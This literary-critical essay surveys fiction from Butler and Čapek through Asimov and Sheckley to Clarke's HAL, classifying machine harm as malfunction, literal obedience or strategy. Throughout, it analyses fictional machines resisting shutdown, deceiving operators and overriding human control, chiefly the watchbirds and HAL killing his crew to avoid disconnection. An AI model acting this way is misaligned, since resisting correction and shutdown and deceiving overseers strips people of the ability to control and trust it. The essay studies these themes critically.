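# Fiction in which an artificial intelligence comes to treat its operators as threats

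## Rebellious machines in fiction before the thinking computer

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Saturn. HAL learns that the crew may disconnect it and starts killing them before they can.

Science fiction often features machines that come to see the people they were built to serve as a danger. A machine's *operators* are the people who run, supervise or repair it, or who can switch it off. *The turn* is the point in a story at which the machine begins to choose its actions according to how its operators might respond. Many fictional machines do terrible harm without reaching that point, because they are broken or follow a foolish order literally. HAL does reach it, because it kills based on what it predicts the crew would otherwise do.

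Writers told stories about machines getting the better of people long before they wrote about an artificial intelligence that comes to treat its operators as threats.

### Succession and revolt

On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler was an Englishman then living in the back country of New Zealand's Canterbury province. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied its ideas to machinery in a deadpan tone. He wrote that plants had followed minerals, animals had followed plants, and a "mechanical kingdom" was now following the animals. People kept and improved the machines that served them best, and this shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. The pocket watch had descended from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth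 century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler predicted that people would eventually find themselves the inferior race.

Butler's future machines gain power without intending to. They feel no ambition or jealousy, and they keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. They treat people kindly because they need them to feed them, mend them and, above all, build more of them. The only call to violence in the Press letter is against the machines. Butler demands "war to the death" and wants his readers to destroy every machine, adding that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Later fiction took more from this idea, that machines win because people cannot do without them, than from Butler's evolutionary theory.

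Nine years later, Butler developed the idea at length in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country. He says in a preface to the revised edition that the 1863 article was the first part of the book he wrote. The Erewhonians have acted on the advice in the letter. A learned man persuaded them that later machines might develop more consciousness, however little present ones had, and that it was safer to stop the process early. They scrapped every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached by haggling. In the same treatise, he estimates that people stripped of every tool and garment, and of the knowledge of how to make them, would die out within six weeks. People fight on both sides of the civil war over the question, while the machines do nothing to prevent their own destruction, and nothing in Butler's account suggests that they could have foreseen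 it.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, the machines themselves rebel. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its Robots are workers made of artificial living matter, closer to what readers would now call androids. Early in the English stage version of 1923, the factory's general manager, Domin, tells a visitor named Helena Glory that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. Helena refuses to believe that his typist, Sulla, is a Robot, so he offers to have Sulla cut open. Helena asks Sulla whether she would allow it, and Sulla says yes. She knows that she would "cease to move", and cannot tell whether she is afraid of that. A machine like this cannot come to see its operators as threats, because it has no reason to care what they do to it.

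Now and then, however, a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the Robot to the stamping mill, which grinds it up. Domin considers it "a flaw in the works that has to be removed," but Helena thinks it may be a sort of revolt. Meanwhile Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, is developing pain nerves for purely industrial reasons, as an automatic protection against damage. A Robot that feels no pain will put its hand into the machinery and break its fingers.

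Ten years later, the behavior of a Robot named Radius answers the argument about the cramp. Radius is one of a few hundred Robots that Gall has secretly changed at Helena's request, hoping to make them more human, and he has just smashed the statues. In Helena's drawing room, he tells her that he will not work, does not want a master, and wants to be master over people. Gall examines him by describing the stamping mill in detail, and Radius trembles. Gall then says that Helena has had him excused, listens to his heart again, and finds it calmer.

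Radius knows that his operators can destroy him, and he dreads it, but he shows little cunning. He smashes things in plain sight, announces his ambitions to the manager's wife and tells her more than once to send him to the mill. He survives because she pities him and writes a note to spare him.

The Robots plan much better as a group. An organisation founded at Le Havre issues a manifesto declaring man an enemy and a parasite, and ordering Robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and return to work. By the time the managers hear of it, the Robots hold the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. They have also boarded the gunboat that Domin had ordered in case of trouble and disabled the telephone. The managers run twelve hundred volts through the garden railing, which kills the first Robots to touch it, and keep a lamp burning as a sign that humans still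 hold the power works. Then the lamp goes out, and the Robots come in through the windows and doors.

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the Robots move against people who might resist, and in that sense they already act on a forecast of what people will do. But the decision to rebel happens offstage, in another country, and Domin cannot work out who started it. By the time the rebellion reaches the island, it is a war between two populations, with the Robots outnumbering the humans by at least a thousand to one. The managers also think in terms of populations. Before they know how bad things are, they plan to build "National Robots" in different colours and with different languages, so that the Robots of one factory will hate those of every other and never combine again. The play's original Czech subtitle, "kolektivní drama" (collective drama), seems exactly right.

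The revolt in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* is modeled on a human revolution. When Radius is asked in the epilogue why the Robots destroyed mankind, he replies that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and he recommends reading history. Čapek felt that critics made too much of the machines. He wrote in a reply, quoted in Seton Hill University's introduction to the play, that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

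The revolt is also a strategic disaster. The managers' only real hold over the Robots was the manuscript that explained how to make them. Domin had planned to sail away with it and dictate terms, but Helena had already burnt it. The Robots kill everyone who might have reconstructed it, sparing only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands. A year later eight million Robots have died, no more can be made, and the survivors are begging Alquist for a formula he never knew. Butler had pointed out that machines would depend on people to continue their species, and Čapek's Robots discover this after they have won.

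### Asimov's answer

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, thought the plot in which a robot destroys its maker had gone stale. He attributed its popularity to what he called the *Frankenstein complex*, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, meaning a dread that any artificial being will turn on its creator. In his stories, engineers find the public's dread tiresome. He argued that people put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, and would surely build safeguards into robots too.

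Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws.

Self-preservation ranks last among Asimov's laws, which keeps his robots from coming to treat their operators as threats. A robot has to walk into a furnace if its owner tells it to, just as Sulla would have gone to the dissecting room. Asimov's makers include the Third Law because robots cost money, which is roughly why Gall wants pain nerves. In "Runaround", they have strengthened that law too much in Speedy, an especially expensive robot on Mercury. A man rather casually sends Speedy to fetch selenium from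 a pool in a dangerous spot. The weak order pulls it towards the pool and the strong drive to protect itself pushes it away, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. The men waiting for the selenium may die as a result, although Speedy bears them no ill will and is not planning anything.

Asimov himself later exposed a weakness in the ranking of the laws. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines manage the world's economy under the same laws. Members of a movement hostile to the Machines have been quietly disregarding their instructions and suffering small setbacks, such as a firm losing business or a manager losing his post. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, works out that the Machines are arranging these setbacks. Humanity would suffer if anyone wrecked the Machines, so the First Law, which forbids harm to people, requires them to protect themselves, even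 though self-preservation ranks last as a goal in itself. The story comes very close to showing an artificial intelligence that begins to treat its operators as threats, though in a mild form, since nobody dies and Calvin approves.

### From the robot worker to the installed computer

Asimov's Machines also differ from Radius and Speedy in that they cannot move around. The electronic computers of the 1940s filled whole rooms and had staff to look after them. Over the next two decades, many writers put their dangerous machines in buildings, ships or networks instead of humanoid bodies.

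A Robot in *R.U.R.* can stab a man in the back, but a computer housed in a cabinet full of valves cannot move and can act only through the equipment wired to it. Writers made up for this limitation by giving the computer control of things its operators could not do without for long, such as the air in a spaceship, a nuclear arsenal or the telephones of the whole planet. Butler's warning about dependence had been rather abstract when it concerned steam engines in general. It is much less abstract for a handful of people who are thinking of turning off the machine that supplies their air.

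The installed computer can also easily find out what its operators are doing. Radius learns of the stamping mill because Helena and Gall tell him about it, but a computer that runs a ship can learn what the crew are saying and doing about it from the cameras, microphones and maintenance records it needs for its work.

Unlike Domin, the operators of a single computer can stop it with one act, by switching it off, if they are willing to bear the consequences. Domin faces millions of Robots, and his power over them is spread across a whole factory, with its stamping mill, electric railing and secret formula. As early as 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, mentioned in a BBC radio talk that people might keep thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments. In another talk that year, he said that we should expect machines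 to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) presents the new situation, in which a computer treats its operator as a threat, in about a page, though I would not call it subtle. Engineers join the computers of every inhabited planet into one machine, and one of them asks it whether there is a God. The machine replies that now there is. Another engineer leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut so that nobody else can use it. Brown does not explain the lightning. The machine has had no time to develop a grievance, and it acts when a man reaches for the switch.

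In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), published four years before HAL appeared, the rebellion develops more slowly. Satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into a single network, and every telephone on Earth rings at once. As odd failures follow, a group of engineers discuss them and begin to suspect that the network has become conscious, with the telephone switches acting as nerve cells. They decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites have already stopped responding to commands from the ground.

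Not every computer in such a position becomes an enemy. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the computer that runs much of the Moon's machinery becomes conscious after years of added memory and duties, and it befriends the technician who repairs it. He keeps its secret, and it joins his revolution against the authorities who own it. Here too, people depend on the computer, it can watch them, and it can be switched off, but the one operator who knows it is conscious has no wish to switch it off.

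Operators who have reason to use an installed computer face a difficulty that Domin did not. Destroying a Robot cost him a hundred and fifty dollars' worth of stock, so when one dropped its tools and gnashed its teeth, he could send it to the stamping mill without determining whether it was faulty or rebellious. A crew that depends on a single computer cannot act so quickly. They run tests, argue and put off the decision, while the machine may be listening.

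## Malfunction, literal obedience and strategy

When an installed computer does something alarming, its operators may disagree about what is wrong with it, as Domin and Helena did about the Robots. A machine can do the same damage for different reasons, so examining the damage more closely won't settle the disagreement.

### One death, three explanations

In a hypothetical research station on the sea floor, a computer controls a heavy door between two compartments. One night a technician steps into the doorway, and the door closes and crushes him.

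Perhaps a sensor had failed, so the computer did not detect anyone in the doorway and closed the door as it did every night at that hour. This is a *malfunction*, in which a fault causes the harm without any aim behind it.

Or perhaps every sensor was working, and the station's managers had ordered the computer to hold the pressure in the inner compartment no matter what. When the pressure began to drop, the computer closed the door while a man was in the doorway, because the order did not mention people. This is *literal obedience*, in which a machine carries out an instruction exactly, but in a way its operators did not intend.

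Or the technician was on his way to the off switch in the next compartment, and the computer predicted that he would use it and closed the door to stop him. This is *strategy*, in which the machine's choice of action depends on what it predicts somebody else will do.

We can apply this definition by changing only what the computer expects the man to do next, and keeping the door, the orders, the pressure and the man the same. Suppose it now expects him to walk past the switch and make a sandwich. The computer with the broken sensor still crushes him because it has no expectations about him. The computer holding the pressure also crushes him, as it would crush any object in his place. The computer guarding its switch lets him through to the kitchen.

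Even if the technician meant no harm and the computer misjudged him, it killed him for a strategic reason. Strategy can also be benign. A computer that warms the bunks because it expects the crew to go to bed soon is also acting on a forecast of what people will do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett kept a newspaper clipping from December 1981 about a real malfunction. At a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, a faulty robot arm pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down before he went in. Dennett describes the case in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* and reissued in 2020 with an introduction by David Stork. Machines kill workers somewhere in the world every day, but Dennett argues that a Philadelphia newspaper reported this accident in Japan because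 the public thought of a robot as a machine that might have a mind, and perhaps evil intentions. The victim was also the sort of person a rebellious machine would attack in a story, since he repaired the arm and could have shut it down. But nothing in Dennett's account suggests that the arm predicted anything about him, and it would presumably have moved the same way whatever he had come in to do.

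### Wiener's warning

The classic account of literal obedience comes from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He worried about machines that learn, such as the checkers programs that were starting to outplay the people who wrote them, and he took several of his examples from tales of magic.

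One of these was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which an elderly couple use a charm that grants wishes to ask for two hundred pounds. They then learn that machinery at the factory where their son works has killed him. The company denies liability but offers them two hundred pounds in compensation. The couple receive exactly what they asked for, but they had not thought to add that they wanted their son alive, because no human listener would have needed to be told.

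Wiener argued that a machine could do the same to us. If we start a machine and cannot effectively interfere with it afterwards, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then advises a government on when to fire its missiles. If the scoring rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may recommend a strategy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

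People in Wiener's examples can't interfere, mostly because they are too slow. He thought that we might understand a fast machine in principle, but only long after our criticism could do any good. The machine does nothing to stop people from interfering. The computer that guards its off switch would be a different problem, since its operators might see the danger in time and still fail to reach the switch.

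Wiener's advice also works better with a machine that obeys literally than with one that acts strategically. If a literal machine follows a foolish order, its operators can write a better one, and it will follow that too. The operators of a strategic machine have to consider what it will do once it learns that they are rewriting its orders.

### Beliefs, desires and chess

So far the sea-floor computer has "expected" things and "worked out" where a man was going. Is it fair to talk about a machine in this way? Dennett says that it is whenever such talk helps us to predict and explain what the machine does. He calls a thing an *intentional system* if we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, along with enough rationality to work out what it ought to do given those beliefs and desires. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's term here. It covers beliefs and desires in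 general, and not only things done on purpose.)

His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was mounting a fierce attack on its king, Deep Blue captured a pawn on another part of the board. It had calculated that it had time to take the pawn before the attack could hurt it. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, would never have dared to make that move. The natural way to explain the move is to say that Deep Blue wanted the pawn and believed that Kasparov could not punish it for taking it.

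Deep Blue's capture also passes the test for strategy, because its choice depended on what it predicted Kasparov would do. A chess program compares its possible moves by working out how the opponent could reply. If Deep Blue had found a reply that let Kasparov's attack arrive one move sooner, it would presumably have defended its king instead of taking the pawn.

Nobody had any reason to fear Deep Blue, though. All its beliefs and desires were about the chessboard. Campbell and his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu could have switched it off mid-game, and it would have done nothing to stop them, because nothing in its calculations represented them or the switch. Dennett makes a similar point about cheating, which he calls "literally unthinkable" for such a machine. To see its operators as threats, a chess computer would first need some representation of its surroundings.

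Dennett also describes *higher-order intentional systems*, which have beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires. He thinks a system must be of this kind to be held morally responsible. He adds that having such beliefs and desires also makes duplicity possible, including deceiving others.

The sea-floor computer shows why deception takes more than prediction. To crush the technician on his way to the switch, it needs only a belief about what he will do. If it instead sounded a false fire alarm at the far end of the station to send him the wrong way, it would also need a belief about what he will believe. A machine that can deceive is much harder to live with than one that can only slam doors, because its operators can no longer trust what it tells them about the station. Many of the more frightening computers in fiction can both attack their operators and deceive them.

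### Forster's worms and Bierce's chess player

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Kuno, a young man who wants to see the surface, climbs an old ventilation shaft instead of applying for a permit, and forces his way out through the stopper at the top. Air from below escapes with him and collects in a grassy hollow, where he can breathe it. Towards sunset he notices that the flow has weakened, because the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, has closed the gap in the tunnel. He later tells his mother that the Apparatus was "after" him.

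At first, the evidence seems to support Kuno's reading. His respirator, which he would need to walk away, disappears before anything attacks him. A long white worm then comes out of the shaft and wraps round his ankle. It lets him run about the hollow while it works its way up his leg, and other worms wait at the mouth of the shaft. When his feet are bound together, he falls, and they drag him underground.

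But the worms also take the brushwood. Kuno says they were searching the whole hollow and stripping it bare, and brought down everything that could move, including bundles of fern. The Apparatus seems to be clearing the area around a leak. If the worms treat Kuno as they treat the ferns, which cannot run away or report what they have seen, their behaviour probably does not depend on what they expect him to do, and the missing respirator may just have been the first loose object they picked up.

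Kuno's account of a woman's death does not fit so easily. He says that she lived on the surface and came to help him, and that a worm killed her by piercing her throat. The worms may distinguish a rescuer from a fern, or her death may have been an accident in the struggle. Forster gives only Kuno's word for the killing, and Kuno's mother thinks he is mad.

The people in the story do act strategically against Kuno. The Central Committee threatens him with "Homelessness", which means putting him out on the surface to die, and a threat makes sense only if it is expected to change someone's behaviour. In the years that follow, the authorities also abolish respirators, so nobody can visit the surface. Forster attributes this to a general pressure that the Committee merely yielded to, and to people who already thought such trips vulgar, though a suspicious reader might suspect the Machine. When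 the Machine finally breaks down, the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and no worm comes out to save it.

Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899) is harder to classify. Moxon, an inventor, believes that machines can think. One night the narrator looks into his workshop and sees him playing chess against a figure that turns out to be an automaton. The automaton shrugs as if irritated and strikes the table with its fist. Moxon makes his move, cries "checkmate!" and quickly steps behind his chair. A moment later the automaton lunges across the table and strangles him.

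Bierce leaves clues for several explanations of the attack. Just before it, the narrator hears wheels whirring inside the automaton, as if a part had slipped its catch, and the machine's whole body shakes, which sounds like a malfunction. The shrug and the fist suggest a bad loser. As the automaton kills Moxon, the narrator sees on its face a look of deep and tranquil thought, "as in the solution of a problem in chess". That would suit a strategist, although the face is painted and its expression may not have changed all evening.

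The automaton had nothing obvious to gain by killing Moxon. It had already been checkmated, so killing him could not save the game, and he shows no sign of wanting to dismantle it. Bierce does not say that it feared him. Rage seems the most likely explanation, though I don't think the text rules out a slipped gear. If it was rage, the killing was not malfunction, literal obedience or strategy, the three possibilities on the sea floor. In that case the automaton wanted to hurt Moxon, and nobody had ordered it to. It attacked him for what he had just done, and there is no sign that its expectations about what he would do next made a difference.

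Moxon himself passes the test easily. He steps behind his chair because he expects his opponent to take the defeat badly.

### Williamson's cure

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which Astounding Science Fiction published in July 1947, is about unfailingly polite robots. Underhill, who sells clumsy androids in the town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop full of small, graceful black machines called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm.

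The next morning a humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office with a document for him to sign, which would hand over his property in exchange for its service. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to care for themselves. He orders it to get out, but it stays until it has put the form on his desk. Later that day he drives through a stop light in a fury, and another humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

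The humanoids obey their directive literally and on a huge scale. Its author wanted to protect people but set no limit on how much. Almost anything a person might enjoy carries some risk, so the humanoids forbid it. A Kirkus Reviews reviewer writes that they enforce the directive until "anything dangerous, exciting, or new" is forbidden. The directive also tells them to obey people, but they follow orders only when they think it is safe.

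Underhill's wife has meanwhile taken in a lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, who has been fleeing from the humanoids for almost fifty years. Sledge invented them. A single great brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls every humanoid, and he is secretly building a device over Underhill's garage to stop it. The device fails. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful. He says that a tumour had given him the delusion that he invented them, and that they have removed it.

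The operation neutralises an enemy very effectively, since it takes away the knowledge that made him dangerous and he thanks the surgeons. But that leaves open whether the humanoids operated *because* he might try again.

The humanoids might well have operated on Sledge even if they had expected no further trouble from him. Under their directive, a man tormented by the life they have given him needs treatment, whether or not he has a weapon in the garage. Underhill seems to understand this. When he sees what has happened to Sledge, he hurries to assure the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, but does not bother to promise that he will leave Wing IV alone.

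I would call the operation literal obedience, with some hesitation. The humanoids also believe that everyone's safety depends on their service, so in their view an attack on the central brain endangers all of humanity. They could have chosen the same surgery as a precaution. Williamson never shows how they treat a contented man who threatens them, so we can't tell which motive they acted on. Perhaps they don't need a separate policy for enemies, since their treatment for unhappy people also stops their enemies.

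### Sheckley's watchbirds

In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953), a machine first obeys an instruction literally and later plans ways to get around its operators. Watchbirds are flying machines that prevent murder. They detect the brain waves and gland secretions of a person about to kill, and knock him down with an electric shock. Some murderers give off no such signs, so without learning circuits the birds would stop only about seventy per cent of murders. The manufacturers therefore build them to learn to recognize new kinds of murder from experience and to share what they learn. One manufacturer, Gelsen, feels uneasy about this but cannot quite say why.

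Macintyre, his chief engineer, explains that the birds' circuits direct them to stop living organisms from committing murder. The circuits define murder as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. Macintyre calls this arrangement foolproof, but the circuits do not define a living organism.

For a week or so it works wonderfully, and then a watchbird knocks out a man in a slaughterhouse. Others prevent an execution, stop a farmer from whipping his horse and drive a surgeon away from a patient, who dies. An old man with a weak heart dies when a watchbird shocks him for trying to swat a fly. Macintyre concludes that they should have told the birds that some things that look like murder are not murder. Gelsen replies that they would first have to know exactly what murder is and why, and that if they knew that, they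 wouldn't need the watchbirds. I think Gelsen's reply is the best short explanation in any of these stories of why literal obedience is so hard to prevent.

Washington orders a temporary shutdown of the watchbirds. The birds have no central control, but each returns to its factory once a week for repairs, so the engineers plan to switch them off as they come in. Monroe, a manufacturer on the coast, switches off about a quarter of his. Then the senior control engineer at Gelsen's plant reaches for a watchbird, and it knocks him unconscious. Gelsen says this is ridiculous, because the birds have no sense of self-preservation. His assistant engineer invites him to switch one off himself, and adds that he doesn't think any more will come in.

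Gelsen works out that when Monroe's birds went dead, the others compared the data. Nobody had told the watchbirds that they were not living organisms, and they did most of the things that living organisms do. They therefore concluded that switching off a watchbird was murder, which it was their job to stop.

In one sense the watchbirds have been strategists from the beginning. Early in the story, one of them strikes a hired killer named Greco, who is so calm that he gives off none of the usual signs. The bird has worked out from its other data that he is about to shoot somebody. Its makers wanted it to predict what a person will do and act to prevent it, and the story turns when the birds apply the same skill to the makers.

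The blow to the engineer does not prove much, since the bird might be treating his hand as it treats the farmer's whip. The watchbirds' failure to return to the factory is better evidence. Each watchbird has a built-in order to return for repairs, and without them it will wear out within about a year. It stays away because it expects the engineers to switch it off. If it expected only repairs, it would have reason to go, as it did every week until the shutdown.

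The story offers a second piece of evidence when the manufacturers build a faster, armoured machine called the Hawk to hunt the watchbirds. The Hawks destroy seventy-two watchbirds one day and only fifty the next, because the survivors are learning to take cover and each bird that falls passes information to the others. Nobody ordered the watchbirds to hide, and they do it to avoid being destroyed.

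A short review on a University of Sydney website, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, attributes the catastrophe to the birds' capacity to learn, combined with their "absolute literal-mindedness". That is right about where their aim comes from, but a machine can obey an order literally and still be strategic in how it carries the order out. The sea-floor computer could have been doing both. Suppose its only order is to hold the pressure, and switching it off would let the pressure drop. It then has a reason to crush the technician on his way to the switch, even if it cares nothing for its own survival. Nearly any goal could give a machine a similar reason to stop people from switching it off.

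Macintyre tries to reassure Gelsen that the watchbirds have no more consciousness or volition than a car, an IBM calculator or a thermometer. Sheckley later writes that they have no consciousness and feel neither hope nor fear, so Macintyre seems to be right about consciousness, though this doesn't help anyone.

### The thermostat objection

One objection, prompted by Macintyre's thermometer, is that "strategy" may be only a style of description. We can describe a thermostat as *believing* that the room is too cold and *wanting* it to be warmer, and this predicts quite well when the heating will come on. Similarly, one investigator on the sea floor reports that the computer closed the door to stop the technician, while another reports that a signal from a camera set off a series of switches, the last of which closed the door. Both reports are true, so a strategic machine might differ from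 an ordinary one only in how we describe it.

Dennett's early work is rather open to this objection. According to a blog post called *The Intentional Stance* (2014), his thesis in the 1970s was that a thing is an intentional system if and only if it is advantageous to regard it as one. The post also reports F. C. Young's 1979 complaint that once we start ascribing beliefs to something, we have no reason to stop at any particular level. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold, or that it believes that it believes this, and so on forever.

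We can grant that both investigators are right and still use the test, because it depends on what the machine would have done, whichever description we prefer. A thermostat set to eighteen degrees turns on the heating whenever the room gets colder than that, whether its owner is asleep or coming down the stairs with a screwdriver to take it off the wall. We may say that it wants to keep the room warm and that being removed would frustrate this desire, but the owner's approach does not change its behaviour, whereas the watchbirds act differently when people start to switch them off.

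A more awkward case is a door wired to slam whenever anything breaks a beam of light in front of the off switch. It slams on a technician who is heading for the switch and lets him through to the kitchen, so it seems to pass the test without predicting anything. More cases expose the tripwire. If the technician only wants to dust the switch, the door still slams on him. If he telephones a colleague on the surface and asks her to cut the power cable, the door does nothing. A computer that really predicted what people were going to do would let him dust the switch and would respond to the telephone call.

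Dennett treats the thermostat similarly in "True Believers", a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagines improving it bit by bit, for example with an eye that recognises shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. The more ways it has of finding out about something, the more seriously we should take the idea that it has beliefs about it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of the chapter, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one. Strategy seems to come in degrees in the same way. A door with six tripwires is a little harder to fool than a door with one, and a computer that understands telephone calls is harder still.

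This also answers Young's complaint. We should ascribe a further level of belief only when it helps us predict something we would otherwise have missed. Beliefs about beliefs don't improve our predictions about the thermostat, but they do help us predict when the computer will sound the false fire alarm, because it would not sound it for a technician who knew that the alarm was broken.

A fictional door has no hidden workings, so in fiction the distinction does depend on how the story is told. But an author can still show how a machine's behaviour varies. Forster puts ferns in the hollow beside Kuno, and Sheckley's birds come home every week until returning becomes dangerous. Bierce shows only one attack, seen by one witness, and the house then burns down. When a workman later asks the narrator whether he is certain that the automaton killed Moxon, the narrator says he saw it happen, but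 adds that this was many years ago and he would be less sure if asked today.

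## HAL in 2001: killing to avoid being disconnected

Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* gives readers much more evidence than Bierce's story, which shows one attack by one machine. HAL does a series of things to his crew, some of them in nearly identical circumstances, and a short chapter describes his thoughts. Readers still disagree about when HAL begins to act against the crew, and why.

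In Clarke's *2001*, the spaceship Discovery is heading for Saturn with five men aboard. Three are hibernating, while David Bowman and Frank Poole stay awake and HAL runs nearly everything, including the airlock doors. Clarke refers to HAL as "he", and the two men treat him as a colleague. HAL could beat them at any of their board games, but that would be bad for morale, so his programmers made him win only half the time. The men pretend not to know this.

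HAL also has a more serious secret. An alien object buried on the Moon has sent a signal towards Saturn, and Discovery is going there to find out why. The three hibernating men know this, but Poole and Bowman do not, and HAL has orders not to tell them.

### The faulty prediction

Just after Poole receives a birthday message from his parents, HAL announces that the AE-35 unit may fail within seventy-two hours. This postcard-sized card passes HAL's instructions to the motors that keep the main antenna pointed at Earth, seven hundred million miles away. Without it the ship would lose contact. HAL suggests putting in a spare so that the men can check the unit they remove.

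Poole flies out to the antenna in a small pod named Betty. He has to work outside in his spacesuit, so he leaves the pod under HAL's remote control, a standard precaution in case his safety line breaks. He also asks HAL to cut power to the antenna so that the big dish can't swing round and hit him. HAL does everything he asks, and Poole returns unharmed. When Bowman tests the old unit, he finds nothing wrong with it, even under a heavy overload.

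HAL may have lied about the AE-35 unit or made a mistake. Nobody has yet mentioned disconnecting him, and he expects the men to do what he has just suggested. If the alarm was a trick, it is hard to see what he gained by it. Changing the unit did not interrupt contact with Earth, and his advice to check the old one led the men to the evidence against him. Mission Control later says it had suspected several small irregularities over the previous few days, with no obvious pattern. All this looks like a malfunction. HAL could have been preparing an excuse, so that everyone would blame the AE-35 when he cut the link himself, but nothing he has done so far requires that explanation.

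### The lost link

Mission Control radios that its two computers of the same model as HAL both indicate he may have made an error. It says there is no cause for alarm, but the crew may have to disconnect HAL temporarily while experts analyse his program, and a computer on Earth would run the ship in the meantime. Poole waits for HAL to comment, but HAL says nothing. Over coffee Poole lowers his voice and tells Bowman that they may have "a slight case of hypochondria aboard." Both men know HAL can hear them. They talk like this to spare his feelings, and don't yet see any need to talk in private.

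HAL now knows that his operators doubt him and what they may do about it. He then predicts that the replacement unit will fail within twenty-four hours. Bowman asks whether something is bothering him. After an unusually long pause, HAL blames the antenna system or the men's tests, and adds that he is incapable of error.

If HAL is trying to avoid disconnection, his second alarm about the antenna is a mistake, because it convinces Mission Control that he is faulty. He could have dropped the subject and hoped that everyone would forget it. Mission Control's chief programmer, Dr. Simonson, appears on the screen and says that the new prediction confirms the diagnosis. He says that HAL has a conflict in his programming, so the crew must disconnect him and switch to control from Earth. Simonson's voice fades out just before he lists the steps, which are to begin at 2200 ship's time. HAL reports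 that the AE-35 unit has failed, as he predicted.

The timing strongly suggests that HAL broke the link on purpose. A message takes about an hour to reach the ship, so HAL could not have known what Simonson would say before hearing it. The link fails during the sentence that contains the instruction to begin, though it had carried "Happy Birthday" without trouble. When Bowman tries to aim the antenna by hand, something keeps throwing it off. He thinks a spurious control signal is to blame, and the central computer controls the antenna's motors.

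Cutting the link silences Simonson and stops Mission Control from using a computer on Earth to run the ship while HAL is disconnected. The failure also seems to prove that HAL was right about the unit, so Poole and Bowman decide to apologise. HAL asks whether their confidence in him is fully restored, and Bowman says that of course it is. Like the false fire alarm on the sea floor, this deception works only if HAL has judged correctly what the men will believe.

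### Poole and the sleepers

Poole goes outside again to find out what happened to the antenna. He takes the same pod to the same place, and HAL again controls it while he works in his suit. This time the pod drives into him and drags his body away towards Saturn by the safety line.

The two trips nearly match the sea-floor test for strategy, in which only the machine's expectations change. HAL could have killed Poole just as easily on the first trip, but he switched the power off and on when told to. By the second trip, he has heard the order to disconnect him and has lost, or cut, the link with Earth. He can expect Poole to discover that the AE-35 still works, or to point the antenna home again so that Simonson can finish his list. An accident with the pod would also fit what Bowman sees, and Bowman does not want to believe that HAL murdered his friend.

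Regulations require Bowman to wake a replacement. He decides to wake all three hibernating men and asks HAL for manual control of their units. HAL points out that Bowman needs only one replacement, then suggests the two of them could manage without any. HAL also offers to do the waking himself and advises Bowman to take a pill and rest. According to the study guide LitCharts' *2001*, Bowman takes this resistance as the first sign of outright mutiny. When Bowman turns his request into an order, HAL cites subroutine C1435-dash-4, which puts the computer in charge if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and says Bowman is in no condition to command.

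So far HAL has used only arguments and rules to stop Bowman from getting help from three more people, who could repair the antenna or help disconnect HAL. HAL changes his argument each time Bowman rejects one, as we would expect if he is trying to produce a particular response.

Bowman then threatens to disconnect him. HAL answers that he knows Bowman has been thinking about this for some time. When Bowman repeats the threat, HAL gives in completely, apologises and hands over the controls. Another study guide, Shmoop's *Dialogue With Hal*, says that HAL capitulates, then questions this by adding "or does he." While Bowman is waking Whitehead, the first of the three hibernating men, HAL opens the airlock doors and lets the air out of the ship, killing all three. Bowman barely reaches an emergency shelter, where he finds oxygen and a spacesuit.

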